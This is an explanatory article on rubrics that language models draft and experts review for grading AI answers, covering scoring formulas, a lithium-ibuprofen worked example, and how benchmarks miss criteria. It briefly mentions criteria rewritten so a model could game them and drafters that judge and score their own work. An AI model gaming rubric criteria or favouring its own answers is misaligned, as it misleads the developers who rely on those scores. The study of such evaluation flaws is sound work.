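# Model-drafted rubrics reviewed by human experts, and the blind spots they can inherit

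## What a rubric is and what a missing criterion does to a score

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers to a particular task. Teachers and examiners have long used rubrics, and developers of large language models now use them to test and train their models. Physicians, lawyers and other specialists wrote several of the large collections by hand. Their time is expensive, so many projects now have a language model draft the criteria and ask a specialist to correct or approve the draft. The draft can omit something that matters for the task, and the specialist may not notice.

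### Why open-ended answers need a rubric

A program can check the answer to a sum or a multiple-choice question. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early tests of medical knowledge in language models took this form. But patients' questions often have no single answer that a program could verify. Two competent doctors might reply to the same patient with different words and emphasis, and both replies might be good.

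One way round this is to ask an expert, or a second language model, for a single overall grade. In their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) object that an overall grade compresses many qualities into one coarse signal and gives little insight into why an answer failed. Farrow and colleagues add that language models grading this way show biases unrelated to clinical correctness.

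A rubric breaks a judgement into criteria. Each criterion is one checkable statement that an answer meets or fails, such as "advises the patient to see a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days". Chen and colleagues define a rubric as having criteria that are explicit, clearly structured, separate from each other, and independently verifiable by different graders. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) uses "rubric" for each single statement, but the word more commonly means the whole list.

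### From criteria to a score

Most rubrics attach a weight to each criterion, a number that expresses how much it matters. A judge, which is usually another language model, then decides for every criterion whether the answer meets it. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, a paper from the company Handshake AI, give the usual score for an answer $y$ to a task whose rubric has $m$ criteria:

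$$s(y)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\,v_k(y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max(w_k,0)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k(y)$ is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all positive weights. An answer that meets every positive criterion scores 100%.

Some rubrics also contain criteria for bad behaviour, which have negative weights, so the denominator includes only the positive weights. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, has both kinds of criteria. An answer that shows the bad behaviour loses points from the numerator, and the denominator stays the same. The final score stays between 0 and 1, according to *M$^\star$* (2026), a paper on memory for AI systems that uses HealthBench as a test.

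Choosing the weights is itself a judgement. Tkachenko and colleagues label each criterion critical, major or minor and count these as 5, 3 and 1. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, weights all 30 criteria for a case equally and acknowledges that this does not capture how serious an error is. Experts' weights can also be disputed. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to criteria that a panel thought less essential. The panel was five expert personas simulated by a language model, so the finding may reflect the model's priorities as much as the experts' mistakes.

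Using a model as judge saves a lot of labour but is somewhat less accurate. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test in which AI systems try to reproduce published machine-learning papers, experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at a paper. The chosen model judge reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.83 against human experts' marks. Some pipelines also restrict what the judge sees. Tkachenko and colleagues show their judge the answer and one criterion at a time, without the original question, so it has no opportunity to raise a point that the rubric lacks.

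In training, the score becomes a reward. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the judge marks them against the rubric, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers value this for medicine, law and similar fields, where no program can verify an answer directly. Including a point that no criterion covers does not change the reward.

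### What it costs to write rubrics by hand

Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 medical dialogues, or nearly ten per dialogue.

PaperBench has far fewer tasks and much longer rubrics. Starace and colleagues covered 20 papers and arranged each rubric as a tree, in which broad requirements branch into narrower ones and the judge marks only the ends of the branches. The 20 trees contain 8,316 of these pass-or-fail items in total. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it over several rounds, and one of the paper's original authors then checked it. The process lasted several weeks per paper, and each rubric, together with a short document of clarifications, took many tens of hours on average. The team found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality, so hiring more writers would not have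 solved the problem quickly.

Chen and colleagues cite this cost as their direct motive for automating the drafting. Starace and colleagues had made a preliminary attempt at this for PaperBench. They found that models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, were excellent at helping them understand a paper but could not write a reliable rubric from start to end, even after much work on the instructions. Models have improved greatly since then. But the rubrics were also so complex that people found it challenging to review and correct a model's version, and better models would not obviously solve that problem. Starace and colleagues still thought that workflows combining models and humans might be fruitful.

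### A worked example: lithium and ibuprofen

In this invented case, a patient who takes lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is a good choice for back pain. A language model drafts a rubric with three sound criteria, weighted 4, 3 and 3. The draft lacks a fourth criterion, weighted 10, which requires a warning that ibuprofen can raise lithium to toxic levels. The table compares two answers, A and B.

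| Criterion | Weight | In the draft? | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names back-pain symptoms that need urgent care | 4 | Yes | Met | Met |
| Advises the patient to stay active | 3 | Yes | Met | Met |
| Warns that ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding | 3 | Yes | Met | Not met |
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise lithium to toxic levels | 10 | No | Not met | Met |
| **Score on the draft** | | | 10/10 = 100% | 7/10 = 70% |
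| **Score on the full rubric** | | | 10/20 = 50% | 17/20 = 85% |

Ibuprofen does interact with lithium. In *IBUPROFEN Tablets, USP* (2025), the drug's prescribing label, PD-Rx Pharmaceuticals describes a study of eleven healthy volunteers in which ibuprofen raised minimum lithium concentration by 15% on average and cut the rate at which the kidneys cleared lithium by 19%. The company advises doctors to watch patients on both drugs carefully for signs of lithium toxicity. A 15% rise would be minor for many medicines, but the gap between a useful dose of lithium and a harmful one is very narrow, as Hassan, Khalid and colleagues (2013) explain in *Lithium Toxicity in the Setting of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Medications*, a report of a poisoning case. *Interaction between Ibuprofen and Lithium carbonate*, an entry in the drug interaction database DDInter, classes the combination as major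 and mentions numerous published reports of toxicity, some severe, after patients started ibuprofen or related painkillers. The weight of 10 reflects how bad the outcome can be, not how common it is. The interaction is well enough known that the NHS lists ibuprofen among the drugs that can change lithium levels in *Cautions with other medicines*, a page for patients.

Answer A gets a perfect score on the draft rubric but half marks on the full one, and the ranking of the two answers reverses. A developer who used the draft to compare two chatbots would prefer the one that left out the lithium warning.

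The size of the distortion follows from the formula. Suppose the weights in the draft add up to $W$, the missing criterion has a positive weight $w$, and an answer scores $s$ on the draft. If the answer fails the missing criterion, its score on the full rubric is

$$\frac{sW}{W+w}$$

so the draft overstates the score by a factor of $1+w/W$. In the example both $W$ and $w$ are 10, and the factor is 2. Had the missing criterion been a small courtesy with weight 1, answer A would have fallen only from 100% to 91%. If the answer meets the missing criterion, its full score is $(sW+w)/(W+w)$, and the draft understates any score below 100%. Answer B loses 15 points in this way.

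The effect of a missing criterion also depends on how an expert would have phrased it. Suppose the full rubric had included a penalty, "recommends ibuprofen without mentioning lithium", with weight −10. An answer that met the three sound criteria and incurred the penalty would score (10 − 10)/10, which is zero. Leaving out the criterion would then raise the answer's score by 100 points instead of 50.

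Farrow and colleagues measured something similar on real data. They took 490 pairs of answers to medical questions, one correct and one containing a false claim, and checked how often a rubric gave the correct answer the higher score, counting a tie as half. On this measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. They then removed the criteria that checked specific medical facts from one set of detailed, model-written rubrics. On the hardest pairs, the measure fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. This removed far more than a single criterion, because 79% of the criteria in those rubrics concerned specific facts, but it shows that true and false answers often tie when no criterion checks the fact in question. The paper opens with an illustration in which a safe instruction and a hundredfold dosing error receive indistinguishable scores from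 the same rubric and judge.

Adding a catch-all criterion, such as "the answer is medically accurate and safe", can help a judge catch the lithium problem, but only if the judge already knows about that danger. When Farrow and colleagues tried a single generic rubric for all questions, its criteria on factual accuracy and medical guidelines did the most to separate good answers from bad ones. But the results varied widely depending on which model served as judge, and more specific rubrics reduced that variation.

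### Wrong criteria and missing criteria

Suppose the drafting model had made a different mistake and written "advises two weeks of strict bed rest" with a weight of 3. A doctor who reads the draft will strike that line out, because it is on the page and the doctor needs only to recognise it as bad advice.

The draft is missing a lithium warning, but every line in it is correct, so the doctor has nothing to strike out. The list also looks careful because it already includes a safety warning about ibuprofen. The patient's question mentions lithium, so a doctor who rereads it has a cue, but must still think of the interaction, decide it deserves a criterion, and write one.

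Standard measures of rubric quality can have the same difficulty. Aich and colleagues sort the ways in which a rubric can fail into nine types and treat missing criteria separately from misaligned ones, which measure the wrong thing. They damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in known ways and checked which of 17 quality measures moved. One measure comes from the psychologist C. H. Lawshe, who proposed in 1975 that a panel vote on whether each item in a test is essential. For a panel of $N$ experts, of whom $n$ call a criterion essential, the ratio is

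$$\frac{n-N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio runs from −1, when nobody calls the criterion essential, to +1, when everybody does. When Aich and colleagues rewrote criteria so that a model could game them, the average ratio fell sharply. When they deleted criteria instead, the average stayed about the same, and the clearest change was a shorter list.

This is unsurprising because the average covers only the criteria that remain. If five doctors all call the three drafted criteria in the lithium example essential, the draft gets a perfect +1. Aich and colleagues could see that the list was shorter because they had the original rubric for comparison. A doctor reviewing a new draft has no original to compare it with, and three criteria may be a sensible number.

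Language models that act as critics show the same asymmetry. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, describes an experiment in which another team planted defects in a grading key and asked models to find them. A model working alone caught inserted items six to seven times more often than omitted ones. The team's explanation is that a reviewer can question only what it can name, so confirming that nothing is missing means listing everything that should be there. That reasoning would apply to human reviewers too, but the experiment tested models, so the ratio may not hold for doctors.

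An omission is a criterion that matters for the task but is absent from the rubric. It has to matter for the task because good rubrics leave some things out on purpose. Tkachenko and colleagues want the fewest criteria needed and would drop any that every current model already meets. The *ClinConsensus* team found in a pilot that too few criteria missed the core of a case and too many spread the grading across minor details. Experts can also disagree about what belongs, and Starace and colleagues say that many different versions of their own rubrics would have been no less valid. A criterion that appears in one expert's rubric but not another's is therefore only a possible omission until someone shows that an answer that doesn't meet it is worse.

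An inherited blind spot is an omission that comes from something the drafting model does not know or overlooks, and that survives expert review. If the model never raised the lithium interaction and the doctor approved the three criteria as they stood, the rubric has an inherited blind spot. If the doctor noticed the gap and added the warning, the final rubric has no omission. If the doctor wrote the three criteria without a draft and forgot about lithium, the rubric has an omission, but not an inherited one. Such omissions do occur. When Farrow and colleagues inserted errors into answers to HealthBench questions, the physicians' own rubrics often gave the altered answer the same score as the original.

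## How models draft rubrics and experts approve them

Projects always follow a similar basic sequence. A team gives the drafting model some material about the task, the model writes criteria, one or more people review them, and at some point the review stops. But teams make very different choices at each step, and those choices affect how likely a reviewer is to notice and fill a gap such as the missing lithium warning.

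*Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese technology company ByteDance produces rubrics for XpertBench, a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law, education and medicine. An expert writes each task and a reference answer that shows the standard a good answer should reach. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then drafts a rubric from the task and the reference answer. The task's author or another expert refines the draft and gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 10. At least one further expert in the same field reviews the result and requests changes until no issues remain. Senior experts also spot-check about 30% of the tasks.

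### What the drafter has to work with

The simplest option is to give the drafter only the task. *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan et al., 2026) did this for 120 PowerPoint editing tasks, giving Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the task, the scoring rules and a description of the code available for inspecting slides. The prompt asked for a rubric "as comprehensive as possible" and, in the next line, "as concise as possible", so the model had to decide what to leave out. This can work for PowerPoint because the instruction usually states most of what the user wants. But in the lithium example, the patient's question does not mention toxicity, so a drafter given only the question would need to have learned about the interaction in training.

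A reference answer gives the drafter an expert's knowledge. If the answer warns about lithium, the drafter only has to turn that warning into a criterion. But the answer contains only what its author thought to mention. XpertBench allows the same expert to write the reference answer and later refine the draft. A point the expert forgot will be missing from the answer and probably from the draft, and the expert may well overlook it again during the review.

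*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 5,620 consultations between physicians and real patients on JD Health, a large Chinese online health platform. Every consultation includes images that the patient uploaded. The team cut each conversation off at a clinically difficult moment and gave Claude Opus 4.7 the conversation up to that point and the physician's actual reply. These replies show what practising doctors considered worth saying, but the platform limits message length and expects physicians to respond within roughly 20 seconds.

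The reply is a starting point for these rubrics, and reviewing physicians remove or revise criteria that follow it too closely. On a sample of 200 cases, the original replies scored 50.33% on the finished rubrics, so the rubrics do not simply copy the replies. The score does not show whether the drafter or the reviewers added the criteria that the replies did not meet.

A team can also show the drafter what later happened to the patient. The outcome may reveal that the patient needed a warning nobody gave. It is less informative about dangers that did not lead to harm. If the patient took ibuprofen and did not get lithium poisoning, the record would give the drafter no particular reason to mention lithium.

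*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) asked practitioners to explain their reasoning before any model wrote a rubric. Its 223 tasks, most of them based on real incidents at work, test whether a model recognises what kind of problem it faces. For each task, the practitioner's notes include the key insight, the facts or signals that an answer must recognise (12.2 on average) and the mistakes that an answer is likely to make (8.3 on average). The drafters then receive these notes.

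In one KWBench task, a manager needs a performance improvement plan, a document that sets targets for an employee whose job is at risk. The employee is a disruptive engineer who once sued a former employer. Goals such as "participate in code reviews" are a mistake, because the engineer could later argue in court that colleagues refused to cooperate. One criterion therefore requires every goal to be achievable by the engineer alone. All the frontier models that Maloo tested wrote conventional plans with collaborative goals and scored zero. A model drafting the rubric from the task alone might well have missed this criterion too.

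*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026) gives the drafting model the richest source material. It tests how well AI agents can rewrite 51 published research papers from short summaries and other materials. GPT-5.4 drafts each rubric from the entire original paper, so a reviewer can compare the two and see what the draft has left out. A doctor can also compare a draft rubric with a reference answer, but that will not reveal a warning missing from both.

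### What the expert may do with the draft

Some teams mainly ask experts to select criteria. *Baichuan-M2* (Baichuan-M2 Team, 2025) describes a medical model trained with rubric scores as its reward. The team first had language models write the rubrics from instructions and a few examples, but these rubrics were too uniform and did not always cover the core points of a case. The team then brought in medical experts to name the broad dimensions to assess, such as diagnostic accuracy, sound treatment or empathy. Models generated many candidate criteria for those dimensions, and clinical experts selected the ones that suited each case and weighted them from −10 to 10.

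Selecting is quick, and a long list of candidates can remind a doctor of something they would otherwise have forgotten. But if no candidate mentions lithium, the selected ones won't either. The team calls this step "expert selection and customization" but describes only the selection.

Choosing the dimensions lets experts influence the rubric before the model writes any criteria. If a doctor made "interactions with the patient's other medicines" a dimension, the model would have to consider interactions in every case and would be more likely to include the lithium warning. A doctor could do this once for thousands of cases. The team's example dimensions are much broader, and a model could write several sensible criteria under "sound treatment" without mentioning lithium.

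XpertBench lets experts write new criteria. Liu and colleagues require each criterion to test one thing, name concrete content and be clearly true or false of an answer. The expert must also label it essential, important or optional, give it a weight and assign it to a category. Drafted criteria need labels and weights too, but the expert does not have to think of the criteria or write them. XpertBench rubrics have 17 criteria on average, so a missing criterion is hard to notice from a draft's length.

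Weighting makes the expert consider how much each listed criterion matters. Leaving a criterion out has the same effect on the score as giving it a weight of zero, but an expert who sets a weight to zero has thought about the criterion.

In MedRealMM, physicians can point out missing criteria, incorrect weights or clinical considerations that the draft overlooks, and Claude Opus 4.7 then revises the rubric. Adding a criterion this way takes little effort, since a doctor can write "mention lithium" and leave the wording to the model. The doctor still has to think of the lithium interaction and check that the revision expresses it correctly.

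Zhou and colleagues reproduce one exchange about athlete's foot. A drafted criterion worth 8 points required both a full course of treatment and advice on daily foot care. The physician corrected the length of treatment and asked the model to split the criterion. The new criteria give 5 points for the treatment and 3 for the foot care, so an answer that omits foot care no longer gets full marks. These changes are useful, but they all concern content that was already in the draft.

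In PPT-Eval, six people edited the drafts directly, spending about 150 hours on the 120 rubrics, or about an hour and a quarter per rubric. Each PaperBench rubric took far longer, but those rubrics were much larger. The PPT-Eval reviewers had to fix more than 81% of the drafts. That figure doesn't measure how often criteria were missing, because many of the faults were in the code that checks the slides, and some rubrics were too strict or too complicated.

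Some criteria were missing, though. One task was to switch a slide on children's eyesight to a three-column layout, rearrange the content into the columns and add a column explaining a medical distinction. The draft included a check for the right layout but none for the rearranged content or the new column, so a reviewer added two checks. This gap was relatively easy to find because the reviewer could compare the draft line by line with the requirements listed in the task, whereas a doctor reviewing the lithium rubric has no such list.

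In KWBench, at least three models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, each draft 15 criteria. One person, Maloo, selects the strongest and resolves conflicts between them. The finished rubric also has 15 criteria, so any criterion that Maloo thinks of independently must replace one that a model proposed, which makes additions harder. Maloo writes that using several models keeps any one model's blind spots out of the rubric, but this assumes that the models have different blind spots. As a separate safeguard, Maloo can check the selected criteria against the practitioners' notes.

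### Who checks the reviewer's work

A second reviewer may know something the first did not, but how much this helps depends on what the second reviewer looks for. XpertBench's second experts examine the factual validity, clarity and weight of every criterion, and whether it tests only one thing. These checks all apply to criteria already in the rubric, so an expert could complete them without asking whether anything is missing, though they could still notice a gap. The senior experts who spot-check 30% of the tasks look at consistency, how easily a judge can apply the rubric, and fit with the task, which comes closest to a check for gaps.

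The PPT-Eval reviewers swapped rubrics for a second round of review. They also tested the rubrics by editing slides to simulate no progress, partial progress and complete success, then checking the scores. If a reviewer leaves one column empty and the rubric still gives full marks, the rubric is flawed. The reviewer still has to think of the mistake, but imagining a bad slide may be easier than thinking of a criterion that the list lacks.

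The Baichuan-M2 team's experts reviewed only some of the rubrics, so the team needed a different kind of check. Language models expanded the selected and weighted criteria into a larger dataset, and the team trained a smaller model on this and other data to write rubrics. This smaller model supplies new rubrics during Baichuan-M2's training without an expert approving each one.

To validate the generator, the team had models produce candidate criteria for 100 cases and asked medical experts to select the best. GPT-4.1 judged the generator's criteria consistent with the experts' selections 92.7% of the time, but it counted two criteria as consistent if they belonged to the same dimension. A warning about stomach bleeding and a warning about lithium would both plausibly count as sound treatment, so a rubric with only the first could appear to match a rubric with only the second. The experts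 also chose from model-written candidates, so if none mentioned lithium, their selections could not reveal the gap. The 92.7% figure shows that the generator covers the same broad topics as the experts' selections, but it is little help in detecting specific omissions.

### When the review stops

MedRealMM has the most explicit stopping rule. Zhou and colleagues write it as

$$K=\min\{k:\mathcal{F}^{(k)}=\varnothing\}$$

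Here $\mathcal{F}^{(k)}$ is the physicians' feedback in round $k$, and $\varnothing$ means they gave none. The review ends at round $K$, the first round without feedback. Similarly, XpertBench's second experts keep sending criteria back until no issues remain.

The rule works well for faults that physicians can see. But a physician may have no comment because the rubric is complete, they missed a gap, or they were short of time, and the rule counts all three as approval.

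Suppose a physician has a 20% chance of noticing the missing lithium warning each time they read the rubric. If the draft has no other faults, there is an 80% chance that the physician will have no comments after the first reading and the review will end without the warning being added. If the draft also has obvious faults that take two rounds of comments to fix, the physician reads the rubric at least three times, and the chance that they miss the omission in the first three readings is 0.8³, or about 51%.

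The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a perverse effect of the rule. A draft gets more readings when physicians can see faults in it, so a better drafter's omissions may receive less scrutiny. The calculation is optimistic because it treats every reading as an independent chance to notice the gap, while a physician who has never heard of the interaction will miss it every time.

Zhou and colleagues also report that they ran three rounds of revision "to achieve convergence", but it is unclear whether three was a fixed limit or they stopped because there were no more comments. If three physicians typically read each case, the 5,620 cases would have required about 17,000 readings, so the physicians probably had little time for each one.

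Other teams stop after a set amount of work. For PPT-Eval, Gandhi and colleagues planned two rounds of human review, then tested the rubrics for 30 of the 120 tasks on two to four deliberately varied attempts at each. They report that this test exposed issues that both rounds had missed, and that they fixed these before scoring any agents. They do not report how many issues there were or whether any involved missing criteria. The other 90 rubrics did not go through the same test.

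Miyai and colleagues reviewed GPT-5.4's rubrics themselves and refined them "when necessary", so a draft stood unless a reviewer found a reason to change it. If reviewers instead had to list what a good answer needs before approving a draft, their approval would be evidence that they had at least considered what might be missing.

KWBench uses a test to decide when a rubric is finished, rather than waiting for reviewers to stop objecting. Maloo asks whether an answer that makes the mistakes predicted in the practitioners' notes could still meet all the mandatory criteria. If so, the rubric is too easy and needs more work. In the lithium example, a practitioner might have predicted that an answer would recommend ibuprofen without considering the patient's other medicines. Such an answer could meet all three drafted criteria, so the draft would fail the test. The test depends on the quality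 of the predictions and does not protect against mistakes the practitioner did not foresee.

### The same model in several roles

The tested models often come from the same families as the drafters and judges. The table lists the roles in each project. For Baichuan-M2, the judge column shows the model that compared rubrics during validation.

| Project | Drafter | Human reviewers | Judge | Models scored | Overlap |
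|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XpertBench, Liu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro | Task author or another expert, then a further expert | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and newer Claude models | Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts, judges and is scored |
| Baichuan-M2, the Baichuan-M2 team | Language models, then a trained generator | Clinical experts, for the seed data | GPT-4.1, comparing rubrics | Baichuan-M2, which trains on the rubrics | Generator starts from a base model with the same core architecture as the system |
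| MedRealMM, Zhou and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, which also revises | Physicians, who comment | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and other Gemini models | Claude Opus 4.7 drafts, revises and is scored |
| PPT-Eval, Gandhi and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | Six people, in two rounds | Claude 4 Sonnet, alongside ordinary code | Claude, OpenAI and open-weight models | Claude 4 Sonnet proposes tasks, drafts, judges and is scored |
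| KWBench, Maloo | At least three models: Gemini, Claude and GPT | Maloo | Gemini 3 Flash | 16 models, including all three drafting families | Gemini drafts, judges and is scored |
| Paper Reconstruction Evaluation, Miyai and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | The benchmark's authors | GPT-5.4 | Coding agents using GPT and Claude models | GPT-5.4 drafts, judges and is scored |

The overlap is unsurprising, because the strongest models are the obvious choice for drafting and judging and are also the ones people most want to test. But a judge may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, which teams can test for by changing the judge. Gandhi and colleagues rescored Claude 4 Sonnet's work with GPT-4.1 on the tasks that needed a model's visual judgement, and 78.3% of the scores stayed within 0.1 of the original on a scale from 0 to 1.

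Zhou and colleagues had three models and a panel of physicians grade the same Claude Opus 4.7 answers to 200 cases. The models' average scores ranged only from 49.33% to 52.71%, while the physicians' average was 59.47%.

But all of these judges used the same rubrics, so replacing one with another can show whether a judge applies the criteria fairly, but not whether the criteria are complete.

A model graded on a rubric it drafted may benefit in a different way. If it has not learned about the lithium interaction, it may leave the warning out of both the rubric and its own answer, and lose no points.

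The rankings do not show whether a model benefits from omissions in a rubric it drafted. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last of the 14 models in XpertBench despite being one of the drafters and the judge. In the test of rewritten papers, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.86 out of 5 for presentation, while OpenAI's Codex averaged 3.59 with GPT-5.4, the model that had drafted the rubrics and judged the results. Claude Opus 4.7 did lead the five models that Zhou and colleagues compared with physicians on a separate sample of 200 cases, but it may just be the best of the five. A drafter could benefit from its own omissions and still come last, because its rank also depends on how well it meets the criteria the rubric does include. Measuring the benefit would require scoring the same answers on a rubric that the model did not draft.

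## What model-drafted rubrics leave out

Several teams have compared model-drafted rubrics with rubrics that experts wrote from scratch. The drafts were unedited, so a reviewer would have had to notice any gaps the teams found.

### Two measures of a draft

The experts' rubric in such a comparison is called the reference rubric. Rubric recall is the share of its criteria that the draft also contains. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, define it as

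$$\text{rubric recall}=\frac{H}{M}$$

where $M$ is the number of criteria in the reference rubric and $H$ is the number of those that at least one drafted criterion matches. They also measure the share of drafted criteria that match nothing in the reference. For a draft with $K$ criteria, this is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k$$

where $u_k$ is 1 if drafted criterion $k$ matches no reference criterion and 0 if it matches one or more. Zhang and colleagues call this the hallucination rate. But a criterion that the experts did not write may still be a good one, so "unmatched share" is a safer name.

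In the lithium example, the full rubric has four criteria and the draft contains three of them, so recall is 75%. The unmatched share is zero, because every drafted criterion is also in the full rubric. If the model had added "uses a friendly tone", recall would still be 75% and the unmatched share would rise to 25%.

### Drafts and human rubrics in RubricBench

RubricBench contains 1,147 tasks, each with two answers and a record of which one people preferred. About 60% are general chat or coding tasks, and the rest cover science and mathematics, instruction following and safety. Zhang and colleagues took the pairs from existing datasets and kept the hard ones. In many of them, the worse answer looks better because it is at least one and a half times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident.

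For each task, two annotators each wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria independently. They saw only the instruction, so they could not tailor the criteria to the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions, keeping the criteria that both annotators supported and removing any that were not essential. Most of the finished rubrics have 4 to 6 criteria.

The team compared these rubrics with those drafted by five published methods. The last column of the table gives a rough count of useful criteria per draft, calculated by multiplying the number of criteria in the draft by the share that match the reference.

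| Drafting method | Criteria per draft | Rubric recall | Unmatched share | Matching criteria per draft (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% | 4.6 |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% | 4.2 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% | 3.1 |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% | 2.0 |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% | 1.6 |

Even the best method, CheckEval, missed nearly half of the human criteria. Zhang and colleagues think it leads because it starts from broad criteria that people chose. Longer drafts did not help much. Auto-Rubric's drafts are three times as long as RocketEval's but contain only about one more criterion that matches a human one. A reviewer who receives 15 criteria may well assume the list is thorough, even though half of what the annotators considered essential is missing.

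The team also tested how much the rubrics matter. Model judges picked the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they had drafted themselves, and with the human rubric. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
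| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The human rubrics beat the judges' own by 22 to 28 points, and by about 27 for most judges. These results come from unusually hard pairs. Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than guessing, which is possible because the team had looked for pairs whose worse answer was misleading. On ordinary pairs, a judge could often choose correctly even with a poor rubric, so the gap would probably be smaller. The gap also reflects two faults in the judges' rubrics, because switching to the human rubric both adds the missing criteria and removes the irrelevant ones.

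Extra computing did not close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Having the models repeatedly refine their drafts also made little difference. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two human criteria picked at random.

A model-drafted rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had small models write five rubrics for each question and asked GPT-5 to grade them. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B judged 61.0% of answer pairs correctly without a rubric, 74.7% with a rubric GPT-5 had rated highly, and 49.3% with one it had rated poorly. GPT-5's grades partly reflected how well a rubric separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so some of this difference comes from how the rubrics were graded. But Chen and colleagues cite a similar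 result from another team, in which simple model-written rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on the JudgeBench benchmark from 55.6% to 42.9%.

### Requirements that the task does not state

Zhang and colleagues distinguish explicit requirements, such as "list three reasons", from implicit ones that a reader has to infer. A walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the request doesn't mention them. They conclude that models check explicit instructions well but often fail to infer implicit ones. The lithium warning is also implicit, because the patient asks about back pain, not drug interactions.

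Two of the team's examples show how this goes wrong. In one, a user asks for Java code that converts any SQL database query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and that handles "all the cases", which is not realistic. The human rubric requires the answer to say so and to state which queries it supports. The model's rubric treats "all cases" as a requirement and also requires particular software libraries that the user had not requested. Using the model's rubric, the judge accepted an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything and rejected one that was honest about its limits.

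In the other example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic for whatever rate the answer assumes, so an answer that invented a 3% rate passed and one that asked for the rate failed.

In both cases the drafter did not check the task's premise, and every criterion it wrote depended on that premise. This is worse than the missing lithium warning because the omission also made the remaining criteria reward the wrong answer. In the lithium example, the three drafted criteria are still sound without the fourth.

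The largest gaps were in safety, where the better answer often refuses all or part of a request. With OpenRubric's drafts, Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly in 25.3% of the safety pairs, far below chance. With human rubrics, which spell out when to refuse, it reached 91.3%. Safety makes up only 7% of RubricBench, about 80 pairs, so these percentages are imprecise, but the 66-point difference is too large to be sampling error.

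### Drafts for medical questions

HealthBench offers a test closer to the lithium case, because physicians wrote its rubrics. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, to draft rubrics for HealthBench conversations. They measure omissions with

$$\text{Missed@}\tau=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{j}\,s(c_i,\hat{c}_j)<\tau\right]$$

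Here $c_i$ is one of the physicians' $m$ criteria, $\hat{c}_j$ is a drafted criterion and $s$ is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The bracket equals 1 if no drafted criterion has a similarity to $c_i$ of at least $\tau$. The measure is therefore one minus recall, where a match is a similarity of at least $\tau$.

At a matching threshold of 0.2, the drafts missed 56.4% of the physicians' criteria, and 55.7% of the drafted criteria matched none of the physicians'. When Dhole and Agichtein gave the model the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar conversations as examples, these rates fell to 41.2% and 41.6%, but the drafts became more repetitive.

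These rates probably overstate how much content was missing. The similarity score seems to rest on shared words, so a drafted criterion that makes the physicians' point in different words could count as a miss. When a language model compared the meaning of the criteria instead, the drafts' average similarity to the physicians' criteria was about 0.5, which would hardly be possible if more than half of the criteria scored below 0.2 for meaning. Some of the improvement may likewise come from the model learning physicians' phrasing from the examples.

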